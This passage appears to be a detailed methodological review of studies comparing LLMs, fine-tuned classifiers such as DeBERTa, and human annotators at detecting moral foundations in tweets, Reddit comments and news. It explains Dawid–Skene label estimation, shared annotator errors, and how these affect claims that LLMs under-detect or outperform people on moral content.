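The LLMs were three Claude models from Anthropic (3.5 Haiku, 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4) and two OpenAI models (GPT-4o mini and o4-mini), all from 2024 or 2025. The classifier was DeBERTa, a much smaller language model from Microsoft, which Skórski and Landowska fine-tuned (trained further) on labelled examples. They first trained it on four-fifths of a corpus and tested it on the rest. They then trained it on one corpus and tested it on the other, to see how well it classified unfamiliar texts.

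The table shows F1 with the simpler of their two prompts.

| Foundation | Twitter: DeBERTa trained on Twitter | Twitter: DeBERTa trained on Reddit | Twitter: Claude Sonnet 4 | Reddit: DeBERTa trained on Reddit | Reddit: DeBERTa trained on Twitter | Reddit: Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Fairness | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
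| Loyalty | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Authority | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sanctity | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.46 |

DeBERTa beat every LLM on every foundation when it had trained on the same corpus. The LLMs did worst on loyalty and sanctity, where they missed 54 to 90 per cent of the positives. Skórski and Landowska found that the LLMs marked fewer foundations per text than the reference standard contained. They concluded that LLMs systematically under-detect moral content, and that this reveals "fundamental limitations in LLMs' moral reasoning capabilities".

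The comparison favours DeBERTa, because its training labels came from the same rule and the same annotators as the test labels. It could learn which texts tend to get at least one vote out of three or four. The LLMs had no comparable training. When DeBERTa was trained on one corpus and tested on the other, its average lead over Claude Sonnet 4 shrank by about 70 per cent. It fell behind on fairness in the tweets and, very slightly, on loyalty in the Reddit comments.

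DeBERTa's published false negative rate and recall should add up to 100 per cent, but they do not in nine of the twelve cases where it trained on the same corpus. For sanctity on Reddit, the published false negative rate is 13.1 per cent, but recall is 56.6 per cent, which implies a false negative rate of 43.4 per cent. The figures probably come from different cut-offs. Comparing the 13.1 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4's 69.5 per cent therefore overstates the gap. DeBERTa still has a clear lead, since at almost the same precision, about 35 per cent, it found 57 per cent of the positives and Sonnet 4 found 31 per cent. The F1 scores in the table are consistent with the published precision and recall.

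The evidence for under-detection depends heavily on the inclusive rule. The reference standard includes every foundation that any annotator marked, so it usually contains more than any one person saw. For Twitter, the shares add up to about 1.6 foundations per tweet under the inclusive rule, but only about 0.8 for individual annotations. Based on the published error rates, Claude Sonnet 4 marked about 1.4 per tweet, and GPT-4o mini marked about 1.0, the fewest of the five LLMs. All the models under-detected moral content compared with several annotators combined, but marked more than the average annotator. This fits the August paper, in which the same researchers used estimated labels and found that LLMs miss much less than people.

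The low scores on loyalty and sanctity match the pattern in the invented example, where the inclusive rule made a good model look poor at rare foundations. But random slips by annotators cannot explain all of the July results. One sign is DeBERTa's high AUC. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive text above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In the example with 50 true positives, most of the inclusive positives are random mistakes that no classifier could predict from the text, so even a perfect detector of care would have an AUC of only 0.62. By contrast, DeBERTa's AUC for sanctity was 0.86 on Reddit and 0.88 on Twitter.

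The real labels must therefore follow patterns that a classifier can learn from the text. These patterns may include moral content that Claude Sonnet 4 missed, habits that the annotators shared, or topics on which at least one annotator usually marked a foundation. The July paper cannot separate these possibilities, because predicting any of them raises DeBERTa's score.

### How prompt wording changes error rates

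Skórski and Landowska also tested a longer prompt, which stated that a text can express several foundations and included instructions meant to raise recall. The table shows its effect on Claude Sonnet 4's labels for the tweets. The balanced accuracies follow from the published error rates.

| Label | False negatives: simple prompt | False negatives: longer prompt | False positives: simple prompt | False positives: longer prompt | Balanced accuracy: simple prompt | Balanced accuracy: longer prompt |
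|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any moral content | 15.2% | 5.5% | 32.8% | 59.8% | 76% | 67% |
| Care | 25.4% | 21.8% | 33.9% | 37.6% | 70% | 70% |
| Fairness | 32.2% | 30.1% | 19.7% | 23.2% | 74% | 73% |
| Loyalty | 67.6% | 61.2% | 8.3% | 15.6% | 62% | 62% |
| Authority | 58.3% | 52.0% | 13.9% | 17.3% | 64% | 65% |
| Sanctity | 64.6% | 41.7% | 9.5% | 21.9% | 63% | 68% |

When Sonnet 4 judged whether tweets had any moral content, the longer prompt cut misses by almost two-thirds but nearly doubled false alarms. With that prompt, the model labelled about 87 per cent of the tweets as moral, more than the 79 per cent that were positive even under the inclusive rule. Most of the other changes also reduced one kind of error and increased the other. Sanctity gained the most in balanced accuracy, about five points, because its miss rate fell by 23 points while its false-alarm rate rose by 12.

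Skórski and Landowska took the need for such instructions as evidence that LLMs inherently under-detect moral content. A simpler explanation is that the prompt's wording changes how much evidence it takes for a model to answer "true". If so, a false negative rate measured with one prompt depends on both the model and the prompt, and is weak evidence of what the model can recognise.

F1 only partly reflects this trade-off. For detecting any moral content, Sonnet 4's F1 rose from 0.877 to 0.899 while its balanced accuracy fell by nine points. Because 79 per cent of the tweets were labelled as having moral content, answering true every time would give an F1 of about 0.88.

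The effect also varied between models. The longer prompt made GPT-4o mini more cautious about authority in tweets: its misses rose from 60.3 to 76.9 per cent and its false alarms fell from 20.1 to 5.5 per cent. On fairness, however, its misses fell from 73.4 to 51.8 per cent with hardly any extra false alarms, and its F1 rose by 0.20. This is much more than the largest gain that Skórski and Landowska mention in their text, 0.078, and it weakens their conclusion that better prompting brought only minimal improvements. (Their Reddit results for o4-mini with the longer prompt are unusable, because every figure repeats the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku.)

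The format of the question can matter as much as its wording. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun et al., 2025) compared prompts that ask about one foundation at a time with one that asks about all five together. On the Reddit corpus, asking about all five raised F1 from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for sanctity. The researchers suspected that each answer helps the model with the others, because foundations often occur together. To test this, they asked about one foundation at a time but told the model which of the other four it had already found. F1 rose by between 0.09 and 0.29, about as much as with the combined prompt. Adding definitions, labelled examples or a request for reasons to the combined prompt made no significant difference.

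### Fine-tuned classifiers

DeBERTa's lead on familiar texts and its weaker results elsewhere are typical of fine-tuned classifiers. Mformer consists of five versions of RoBERTa, another small language model, each trained to detect one foundation. Its developers combined the Twitter, Reddit and news texts, labelled them under the inclusive rule, and kept a tenth for testing. Mformer's AUC on this tenth was between 0.83 and 0.85. It did best on tweets (up to 0.91) and worst on news sentences (0.71 to 0.75). Its developers attribute the lower news scores to how the news labels were made.

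MoralBERT shows that the advantage of training does not depend on the inclusive rule. Preniqi and colleagues trained the model on texts from Twitter, Reddit and Facebook, with separate labels for virtues and vices, and compared it with GPT-4, which they only prompted. On new texts from the same three sources, the best version of MoralBERT had an average F1 of 0.48, compared with 0.31 for GPT-4. When they left the Facebook posts out of training and tested both models on them, MoralBERT scored 0.24 and GPT-4 scored 0.25.

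In *Less Is Moral*, Fu and Rizoiu (2026) present CHARM, a classifier built on Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. They trained it on 30 per cent of Mformer's training data and on *MFTCXplain*, whose annotators also highlighted the words that supported each label. CHARM also takes scores from the word list based on morality as cooperation as input. Without these scores, its F1 on a set of debate arguments dropped from 0.54 to 0.43.

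The table gives the AUCs that Fu and Rizoiu report. They took most of the figures for the other systems from Chen and colleagues, who prompted GPT-4o mini and also fine-tuned it on up to 30,000 of Mformer's training examples. The training data for CHARM and Mformer included texts from the first three collections but not from the last four.

| Collection | CHARM | GPT-4o mini, prompted | GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned | Mformer | MoralBERT |
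|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.87 | 0.77 | – | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Reddit comments | 0.91 | 0.80 | – | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| News | 0.83 | 0.68 | – | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Debate arguments | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Everyday social rules | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Moral rules behind chatbot replies | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Psychologists' vignettes | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

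CHARM leads prompted GPT-4o mini by 0.10 to 0.15 on the three familiar collections. On the four outside collections, it is slightly ahead on one, level on one and behind on two. Fu and Rizoiu write that CHARM matches or beats the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on four of five outside collections, but their results cover only four, and CHARM does so on three of them. The prompted GPT-4o mini scores higher than the fine-tuned version on all four outside collections in this table, although Chen and colleagues report that the fine-tuned version did no worse on the debate arguments.

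The vignettes are the clearest test of recognition. Psychologists wrote each one to describe the violation of a particular foundation, such as a politician using tax money to extend his house, so the labels do not depend on counting votes on ambiguous posts. Prompted GPT-4o mini reached 0.96 on them, its highest score in the table. There are only 132 vignettes, and the model may have seen them in training because they have been public since 2015. Even so, a model that lacked a basic ability to recognise moral foundations in text would be unlikely to score this high.

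## Reference labels estimated by a statistical model

Both voting rules give every annotator's answer the same weight and treat the result as certain. A statistical model can instead estimate how reliable each annotator is and use that to calculate how likely each text is to be positive. Researchers normally measure reliability against correct labels, but here they have none. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the labels and the error rates together. They were working on medical records, where doctors may disagree about a patient and nobody knows the true answer. Skorski and Landowska use a variant of Dawid and Skene's model in the August paper.

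### The Dawid–Skene model

For each foundation, the model assumes that every text has a true label, positive or negative, which nobody observes. Each annotator has an error table, which gives the probability of each answer for each true label. An annotator who finds half of the positives and wrongly marks one negative in twenty has this table:

| True label | Answers yes | Answers no |
|---|---|---|
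| Positive | 50% | 50% |
| Negative | 5% | 95% |

The labels arise in two steps. Chance first decides whether a text is positive, according to the prevalence. Each annotator who reads it then answers with the probabilities in the matching row, without regard to what the others answer. Bayes's rule turns this around and gives the probability of each true label once the answers are known:

P(positive | answers) ∝ prevalence × product of P(answer | positive) over the annotators

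P(negative | answers) ∝ (1 − prevalence) × product of P(answer | negative) over the annotators

Dividing each of the two results by their sum gives the posterior, the probability that the text is positive or negative given all the annotators' answers. The product covers only annotators who read the text.

The category with the highest posterior probability can differ from the one most annotators chose. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example with two categories, in which 20 per cent of items belong to the first. Two mediocre annotators choose the first category for an item, and a better one chooses the second. The mediocre annotators choose the first category for 75 and 65 per cent of items that belong in it, but also for 40 and 30 per cent of items that do not. The better annotator chooses the second category for 80 per cent of items that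 belong in it and for only 10 per cent of items that do not. Multiplying each category's prevalence by the probabilities of the three answers gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975 for the first category and 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768 for the second, so the probability of the first category is only 0.11.

The model also allows for annotators who lean towards one answer. For the annotator in the table, a "yes" multiplies the odds that a text is positive by 10 (50 divided by 5), while a "no" only roughly halves them (50 divided by 95). An annotator has no effect on the posterior if they answer yes equally often to positive and negative texts.

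### Estimating the unknowns

The formula needs the prevalence and the error tables, which are also unknown. Dawid and Skene therefore alternated between two calculations, a method called expectation–maximisation (EM), which they described as "slow but sure". Researchers start with a rough probability for each text, such as one based on the majority vote. They use these probabilities to estimate the prevalence and the error tables, use those estimates to recalculate the probabilities, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

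For example, five texts might currently have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 of being positive. These add up to 2.0 expected positives and leave 3.0 expected negatives, so the new prevalence is 40 per cent. If an annotator marked only the first and third texts as positive, they found 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 of the 2.0 expected positives, or 60 per cent. They also marked 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 of the 3.0 expected negatives, or 27 per cent. These rates go into the next calculation of the posteriors.

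Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, compare this kind of estimate with majority voting. Three radiologists had examined chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the membrane around the lungs. Judged against the majority, they missed 14.5, 25.0 and 15.8 per cent of cases. The model's estimates were 23.5, 35.6 and 25.1 per cent. When two or three radiologists overlook the same case, majority voting does not count their misses, but the model estimates how many such cases there are.

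Despite the large sample, the estimated miss rates had standard errors of between 11 and 17 percentage points, because only about 5 per cent of the men had the condition. An annotator's miss rate for a rare foundation such as sanctity is uncertain for the same reason.

### The priors in the August paper

Skorski and Landowska add priors, which are assumptions about how plausible different values are before seeing the data. Their prior for prevalence is uniform, so every value from 0 to 100 per cent is equally plausible. For each row of an error table, they use a Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to one) with parameters of 2 for the correct answer and 0.5 for the wrong one. The prior mean probability of a correct answer is therefore 2 / 2.5 = 0.8.

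Swapping the meanings of "positive" and "negative" in the model, and adjusting the prevalence and error tables to match, would leave its fit to the answers unchanged. The prior resolves this ambiguity by giving more weight to the version in which annotators are usually right.

Skorski and Landowska used gradual numerical optimisation, rather than alternating updates, to find the prevalence and error tables with the highest posterior probability, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. This estimate combines the fit to the data with the priors and gives one best value for each error rate, without a range of uncertainty.

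The priors have little effect on an annotator with thousands of labels, such as an LLM that has labelled the whole corpus, but they can matter for one with few. In a MAP estimate, the August values of 2 and 0.5 add one correct answer to each row and subtract half a wrong one. An annotator who misses 10 of 20 positives therefore gets a miss rate of 9.5 / 20.5, or 46 per cent, and one who misses 1 of 2 gets 20 per cent. This makes annotators with few labels look slightly more accurate, including many in the news crowd, where the average was 112 annotations each. Passonneau and Carpenter's priors instead add a fraction of a count to every cell.

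### Counting an LLM as an annotator

For each combination of LLM and corpus, Skorski and Landowska fitted the statistical model with the LLM as one additional annotator. The LLM's answers therefore help determine the labels used to score it.

The invented example from the discussion of voting shows how much difference this can make. In it, 20 per cent of texts are positive. Each annotator finds 50 per cent of the positives and wrongly marks 5 per cent of the negatives, while the LLM finds 90 per cent and wrongly marks 15 per cent. Suppose one annotator says yes and another says no. The probability that a text is positive and receives these two labels is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the probability that it is negative and receives them is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.038. Given these labels, the text is therefore positive with probability 0.05 / 0.088 = 0.57.

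If the LLM's answer is yes, the products become 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 and 0.038 × 0.15 = 0.0057, and the probability rises to 0.89. If the answer is no, they become 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 and 0.038 × 0.85 = 0.0323, and the probability falls to 0.13. Either way, the text's more likely label now matches the LLM's answer.

| Annotators' answers | Posterior without the LLM | If the LLM says yes | If the LLM says no |
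|---|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| 1 no | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| 2 yes | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| 1 yes, 1 no | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| 1 yes, 2 no | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| 3 no | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

At these error rates, an LLM's label can outweigh a yes from a single annotator, but not from two annotators who agree. In larger groups, the LLM's label can still determine the result when the annotators' votes leave it close, such as one yes out of three.

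The LLM also contributes far more labels than any one person, because it labels every text. Based on the corpus sizes, its labels make up about 21 per cent of the total for Twitter, 23 per cent for Reddit and 43 per cent for the news texts.

This arrangement can be fair, since each annotator's answers also affect the estimated labels. If the statistical model's assumptions hold and enough texts have several labels, everyone's estimated error rates approach the true ones as the number of texts grows. The estimates can be unreliable if an assumption fails or there are too few labels to determine who is right.

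### Too few labels per text

Walter and Irwig explain how many labels are enough by comparing the number of free quantities in the data with the number of unknowns in the model. Two annotators can both answer yes, both answer no, or disagree in either of two ways. The shares of texts with these four patterns add up to 100 per cent, so only three of the shares are free to vary. The model has five unknowns, which are the prevalence and two error rates for each annotator. Three annotators give seven free shares for seven unknowns, and four give fifteen for nine.

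With only one annotator and one LLM, very different accounts of their abilities can therefore fit the same answers. Under all three of these accounts, both would say yes to 9.6 per cent of texts, only the annotator to 4.4 per cent, only the LLM to 20.4 per cent and neither to 65.6 per cent.

| Account | Prevalence | Annotator finds | Annotator wrongly marks | LLM finds | LLM wrongly marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
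| Both make mistakes | 20% | 50% | 5% | 90% | 15% |
| The LLM is perfect | 30% | 32% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| The annotator is perfect | 14% | 100% | 0% | 69% | 24% |

Adding more texts would never show which of the three accounts is right, but adding a second annotator with the same error rates would. All three answers would then be yes for 4.5 per cent of texts under the first account, 3.1 per cent under the second and 9.6 per cent under the third.

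Having many annotators in the corpus does not help show whether the LLM or the annotators are right if each text has only one human label. The assumption that the LLM is perfect would then fit any set of answers exactly, because each annotator's error table could record how often they agreed with the LLM. But if two annotators with similar texts marked clearly different shares of them as moral, the assumption that the annotators are perfect would fail.

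At least two-thirds of the news segments have only one human label, so the remaining segments must supply most of the evidence about whether the LLM or the annotators are right. They evidently prevent the statistical model from estimating the LLM's error rate as zero, because the published error rates for LLMs on this corpus are well above zero. But the results for news depend mainly on these segments, which are far fewer than the total of 54,867. This problem is much smaller in the Twitter and Reddit corpora, where most texts have at least three human labels.

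Medical researchers have two ways to make up for missing labels. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two tests are enough if researchers give both to two populations with different prevalences. Each population provides three free numbers, and the total of six matches the number of unknowns (four error rates and two prevalences) if each test has the same error rates in both populations. Walter and Irwig's example is a pair of skin tests for tuberculosis. Researchers could try this with the Twitter corpus, where subversion is about five times as common in tweets about Hurricane Sandy as in those about All Lives Matter. They would have to assume that annotators recognise it equally well in both, which is doubtful for such different topics.

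The other way is to bring in outside knowledge through the priors. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* does this with informative priors on the accuracy of an established test. The August paper's priors cannot do this, because they carry about as much weight as two or three texts per row and are based on a general belief that annotators are usually right rather than on measurements of these annotators.

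### Estimating the truth without the LLM

Researchers can avoid the circularity by fitting the model to the human labels alone. They then keep the prevalence and the annotators' error tables fixed and estimate only the LLM's error rates. For a fair comparison, they would estimate each annotator's error rates in the same way, leaving that annotator out of the first fit.

The second step can underestimate the share of positives the LLM finds if it counts each text as partly positive and partly negative according to its posterior. In the invented example with three annotators, the LLM finds 90 per cent of positives, but this method would give 62 per cent. Because the posteriors are uncertain, many negatives count partly as positives, and so count as partly missed when the LLM doesn't mark them.

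A better method is to examine how the LLM's rate of yes answers changes with the posterior. In the example, the LLM answers yes for 18 per cent of texts that no annotator marked (posterior 0.04), 46 per cent of those that one marked (0.41), 85 per cent of those that two marked (0.93) and 90 per cent of those that all three marked (almost 1). These points lie on a straight line from 15 per cent at a posterior of 0, which is the LLM's true error rate on negatives, to 90 per cent at a posterior of 1, which is its true success rate on positives.

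This remedy suits the Twitter and Reddit corpora. It would not work for news segments with a single human label, because the annotators' error rates cannot be estimated from those labels. It also requires annotators to make mistakes independently of one another, and leaving out the LLM does not ensure that they do.

### Mistakes that annotators share

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that, given an item's true label, annotators answer independently of one another. If two annotators each miss half of the positives, the two should miss the same item for a quarter of the positives. Walter and Irwig call this assumption convenient but dubious, because some cases are harder than others and clinicians with similar training tend to misclassify the same patients. Passonneau and Carpenter report that when one of them helped to collect labels for names of people and organisations in text, annotators tended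 to miss the same hard-to-identify names.

Moral annotators are likely to make the same mistakes. Those who labelled the Twitter and Reddit corpora came from one university and trained together, and Trager and colleagues chose their main Reddit annotators partly for how well they agreed with others.

Suppose instead that, of 1,000 texts, 100 express care plainly and 100 express it subtly. Each of three annotators finds 90 per cent of the plain cases and 10 per cent of the subtle ones, and wrongly marks 5 per cent of the other 800 texts. Each still finds half of all the positives, but now they mostly miss the same ones. When the Dawid–Skene model is fitted to their answers, it classes the subtle cases as negatives, so it estimates that prevalence is 10 per cent and that each annotator finds 90 per cent of the positives.

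Suppose an LLM finds 90 per cent of both kinds of case and wrongly marks 15 per cent of the true negatives. Its false positive rate appears to be about 23 per cent, because many of its apparent false positives are subtle cases that the annotators missed. Its estimated balanced accuracy is about 83 per cent, while the annotators' is about 92 per cent. The true figures are 87.5 per cent for the LLM and 72.5 per cent for the annotators.

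Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, found the same effect in a simulation. They generated 1,000 data sets, each with results for 500 people on five medical tests. Four tests worked in similar ways and tended to miss the same infected people, while the fifth made its mistakes independently. When the researchers analysed the results as if all five tests made their mistakes independently, they overestimated the fifth test's false positive rate. Their 95 per cent intervals for this test's accuracy on uninfected people contained the true value in only about 8 per cent of the data sets.

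Mistakes that an LLM shares with the annotators can also inflate its score. If both mark authority whenever a text mentions the police, the statistical model will probably treat those labels as correct, and the LLM will get credit for them. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* reports a similar effect in medicine, where ignoring the dependence between an established test and a new one exaggerated how much the new test added.

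The August results could therefore understate or overstate the LLMs' accuracy. Blind spots shared only by the annotators would inflate the LLMs' false positive rates. Habits shared by annotators and LLMs would make both look more accurate than they are.

### Models that allow for shared mistakes

With four or more answers per text, researchers can check whether the independent model fits. The model predicts how often each pattern of answers should occur, and when annotators share mistakes, they tend to all agree on more texts than it predicts. Keddie and colleagues reanalysed the results of five tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection, in 320 patients in Thailand, and the model with independent errors fitted worst. The estimated proportion of infected patients that a laboratory culture detects ranged from 60 to 74 per cent, depending on which errors the researchers allowed the tests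 to share.

Skorski and Landowska do not report a check of this kind. They could run one on tweets with three or more human labels, since the LLM adds at least a fourth answer. A poor fit would indicate a problem without identifying it. Walter and Irwig caution that other departures from the model, such as observers becoming more sensitive over time, can also produce a poor fit, and that the test may miss a real problem.

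Keddie and colleagues account for shared mistakes by giving each patient an unobserved number that represents how easily all the related tests can detect the disease in that patient. For moral texts, this number could represent how plainly a text expresses a foundation. They recommend allowing for shared errors among infected patients even when researchers are unsure that any exist, because the estimates lose little precision if there are none. Their most general model, which allowed shared errors among both infected and uninfected people, failed convergence checks in 3 to 13 per cent of simulations.

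*Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) tested an alternative that adds a separate term for each pair of tests that may err together. When the researchers knew which pairs to include, the model did much better than one that assumed the tests erred independently. When they did not know, they included every pair and used priors that pull unnecessary terms towards zero. That worked reasonably well if the tests shared errors only among people with the disease or only among those without it, but the model often failed to converge when the dependence was more complex.

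The second approach would be hard to use on the Twitter corpus. Its 23 annotators form 253 pairs, which means 506 terms if each pair needs separate terms for positive and negative texts. Some groups of annotators also have no tweets in common. The six Reddit annotators form only 15 pairs, or 21 if an LLM is added.

Data alone may not show which annotators share mistakes. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu and colleagues cite earlier findings that common checks for poor fit do not reliably identify which tests are dependent. They recommend using knowledge of how the tests work to decide this in advance. For annotators, that could mean grouping people who trained together or hold similar political views. Skorski and Landowska's software can include such group differences, but they did not use this option because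 only the news corpus has information about the annotators' backgrounds.

A model's fit to the data may not show what form the dependence takes. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of methods for evaluating tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that researchers with ten or fewer tests usually cannot tell two common kinds of dependence model apart, although the models give substantially different error rates. Albert and Dodd pointed out this difficulty in 2004. The review proposes a partial gold standard, in which some patients also receive a definitive diagnosis. For moral content, the equivalent would be a random sample of texts that experts label after careful discussion, without seeing the LLM's answers. However, experts can also share blind spots, and no laboratory test can settle whether a text concerns sanctity.

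### What an estimated label means

The model divides texts into two classes that best explain the pattern of answers. Researchers call the classes "care" and "no care", but the calculation doesn't use a definition of care. In the example with plain and subtle cases, the class the model found was plain care. If annotators regularly confused care with general sympathy, the class might correspond to sympathy.

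The Dawid–Skene model also cannot represent a truly ambiguous text, because it assumes that each text has a single correct label and attributes all disagreement to mistakes. Skorski and Landowska nevertheless write that their method captures inherent human disagreement. A posterior of 0.57 for care means that the correct label is slightly more likely to be positive than negative, not that 57 per cent of readers would see care in the text.

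Suppose 100 annotators with the error rates used above read the same text. If 25 of them see care, the model assigns a probability of more than 99.9 per cent to the text being positive. If 20 do, it assigns a probability of about 99.9 per cent to the text being negative. A substantial minority sees care in both cases, and a difference of five annotators does not justify near-certainty in opposite directions. When annotators differ because they hold different moral views, the model counts one side's answers as errors.

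### Comparison with voting

Voting rules have these problems too, because they also rest on assumptions about errors. Their assumptions are usually stronger than the model's, and none of them describes moral annotation well. The inclusive rule is always correct only if annotators never mark a foundation that is absent and at least one of them always notices a foundation that is present. The majority rule gives the best guess at the true label if half of the texts are positive and annotators are equally accurate, make mistakes independently, and are as likely to miss a foundation that is present as to mark one that is absent.

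The Dawid–Skene model can estimate these quantities, whereas voting fixes them in advance. With a prevalence of 20 per cent and annotators who find half of the positives, the model treats an item with one yes from two annotators as probably positive, as the inclusive rule does, but an item with one yes from three as probably negative, as the majority rule does. This supports Skorski and Landowska's description of their labels as falling between the two rules.

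A majority vote also fails when annotators share blind spots. In the example with plain and subtle cases, a majority would mark about 97 of the 100 plain ones and only 3 of the subtle ones. Keddie and colleagues likewise found that wrongly assuming independent errors distorted their estimates much less than treating one imperfect test as perfect. When they treated one test as perfect, their estimates of how often the other tests correctly cleared uninfected people were 10 to 20 percentage points too low, and the 95 per cent intervals never contained the true value.

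## The 2025 ranking of language models against nearly 700 annotators

In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska used estimated labels to rank LLMs among human annotators. They released the paper in August 2025 and presented a revised version that November at a workshop on uncertainty in language processing in Suzhou, China. Their main finding is that LLMs generally rank among the top 25 per cent of annotators by balanced accuracy. They also report that LLMs miss far less moral content than people do.

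### Design and scoring

The abstract names Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The results also include GPT-5 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. The models labelled the Twitter, Reddit and news texts using the short prompt described earlier.

Skorski and Landowska report more than a million queries. The three corpora hold 106,438 texts, so one pass by three models takes about 319,000 queries. The rest presumably came from other models, repeated runs and prompt variants.

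The fitted Dawid–Skene model has an error table for each annotator and for the LLM. The researchers took balanced accuracy directly from these tables. The LLM's percentile rank is its position when it and the annotators are ordered by this score.

Each corpus has its own ranking, so no model was ranked against all of the nearly 700 annotators at once. The annotators are spread unevenly across the corpora, as the table shows.

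| Corpus | Annotators | Share of all annotators | Share of all annotations | Value of one place in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 23 | 3% | 49% | 4.2 points |
| Reddit | 6 | 1% | 23% | 14.3 points |
| News | 654 | 96% | 28% | 0.15 points |

Almost all of the annotators therefore come from the news corpus, where most segments have one human label and the negative labels must be inferred. Twenty-nine people labelled the texts that had several trained readers each.

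### Average error rates

The LLMs rank high mainly because they miss much less moral content than the human annotators do. The table gives the average error rates that Skorski and Landowska report and the balanced accuracies calculated from them.

| | LLMs | Annotators |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 19.4% | 52.7% |
| False positive rate | 16.1% | 10.1% |
| Balanced accuracy | 82% | 69% |

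The LLMs' lower false negative rate adds almost 17 points to their balanced accuracy, and their higher false positive rate takes away three.

The LLMs also mark more texts. If 100 of 1,000 texts express a foundation, the average LLM correctly marks 81 of them and wrongly marks 145 others, while the average annotator correctly marks 47 and wrongly marks 91. At these rates, a researcher who switched from an annotator to an LLM would get about 60 per cent more marked texts, with similar precision (36 per cent for the LLM and 34 per cent for the annotator).

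*Does AI have a "better conscience" than we do?*, an article from Kozminski University, where Landowska works, reports that the LLMs miss moral content between a quarter and half as often as the annotators do, depending on the moral foundation. The gap can be wider in individual results. On Reddit, Claude Sonnet 4 misses an estimated 7.9 per cent of the comments that express sanctity, while the average annotator misses 55.4 per cent.

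The article also states that the average annotator overlooks more than half of the texts that carry moral weight. This is easy to misread, because the error rates are for individual foundations. An annotator who marks authority in a text that expresses sanctity counts as missing sanctity, even though they noticed that the text is moral.

Kozminski University treats false negatives as the dangerous errors and compares the LLM to a vigilant security guard. This view suits some uses, such as a first search for threats that a person then reviews. But the labels in this study combine each virtue with its vice, so they do not separate threats from praise. For example, "Stand with our troops" is a positive example of loyalty, and a system that misses it has not let anything harmful through. Researchers would need labels for harmful posts to test how well a model detects them.

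The two researchers are also turning this work into Moralytics, a platform for measuring and adjusting the moral sensitivity of AI systems, so they have a practical as well as a scientific interest in the result.

### Ranks on any moral content

The claim that the LLMs rank in the top quarter of annotators describes their usual performance on individual moral foundations. They do worse on the simpler question of whether a text has any moral content at all, with percentile ranks from 42 to 54 on Twitter and from 14 to 57 on Reddit. This comparison can't be made on the news corpus because its annotators gave only positive labels.

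These percentiles correspond to exact ranks. On Twitter, where one LLM is ranked with 23 annotators, the 42nd percentile is tenth from the bottom of 24 and the 54th is thirteenth. On Reddit, where one LLM is ranked with six annotators, the 57th percentile is the middle of seven places and the 14th is last.

A model or annotator can score best on every foundation and still not score best when the five answers are merged into one judgement of whether a text has moral content. A single wrong mark is enough for a text without moral content to be counted as moral, so false alarms add up across the foundations. But some misses don't affect the merged answer, because a model or annotator that overlooks one foundation may mark another.

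The average error rates show how large this effect can be. If each of the five decisions about a text is independent of the other four, an LLM wrongly marks at least one foundation on a text with no moral content with probability 1 − 0.839⁵, or 58 per cent. An annotator does so with probability 1 − 0.899⁵, or 41 per cent. On a text that expresses two foundations, the LLM marks no foundations 2 per cent of the time, and the annotator 20 per cent.

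| | Individual foundations | Any moral content, if moral texts express one foundation | Any moral content, if moral texts express two |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM's balanced accuracy | 82% | 66% | 70% |
| Annotator's balanced accuracy | 69% | 62% | 69% |

The LLM's lead falls from 14 points to four or less, which would put it close to the middle of the ranking. False positives overlap more in practice than this calculation assumes. In the July study, Claude Sonnet 4's false positive rates for the five foundations on Reddit would combine to 53 per cent if they were independent, but Skórski and Landowska report 37 per cent for any moral content. The calculation explains why the lead shrinks, but it does not predict that the LLM would come last.

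These ranks give researchers no reason to expect an LLM to do better than a typical trained annotator at separating moral texts from the rest for further study. The case for using an LLM is much stronger when they want to know which foundations the texts express.

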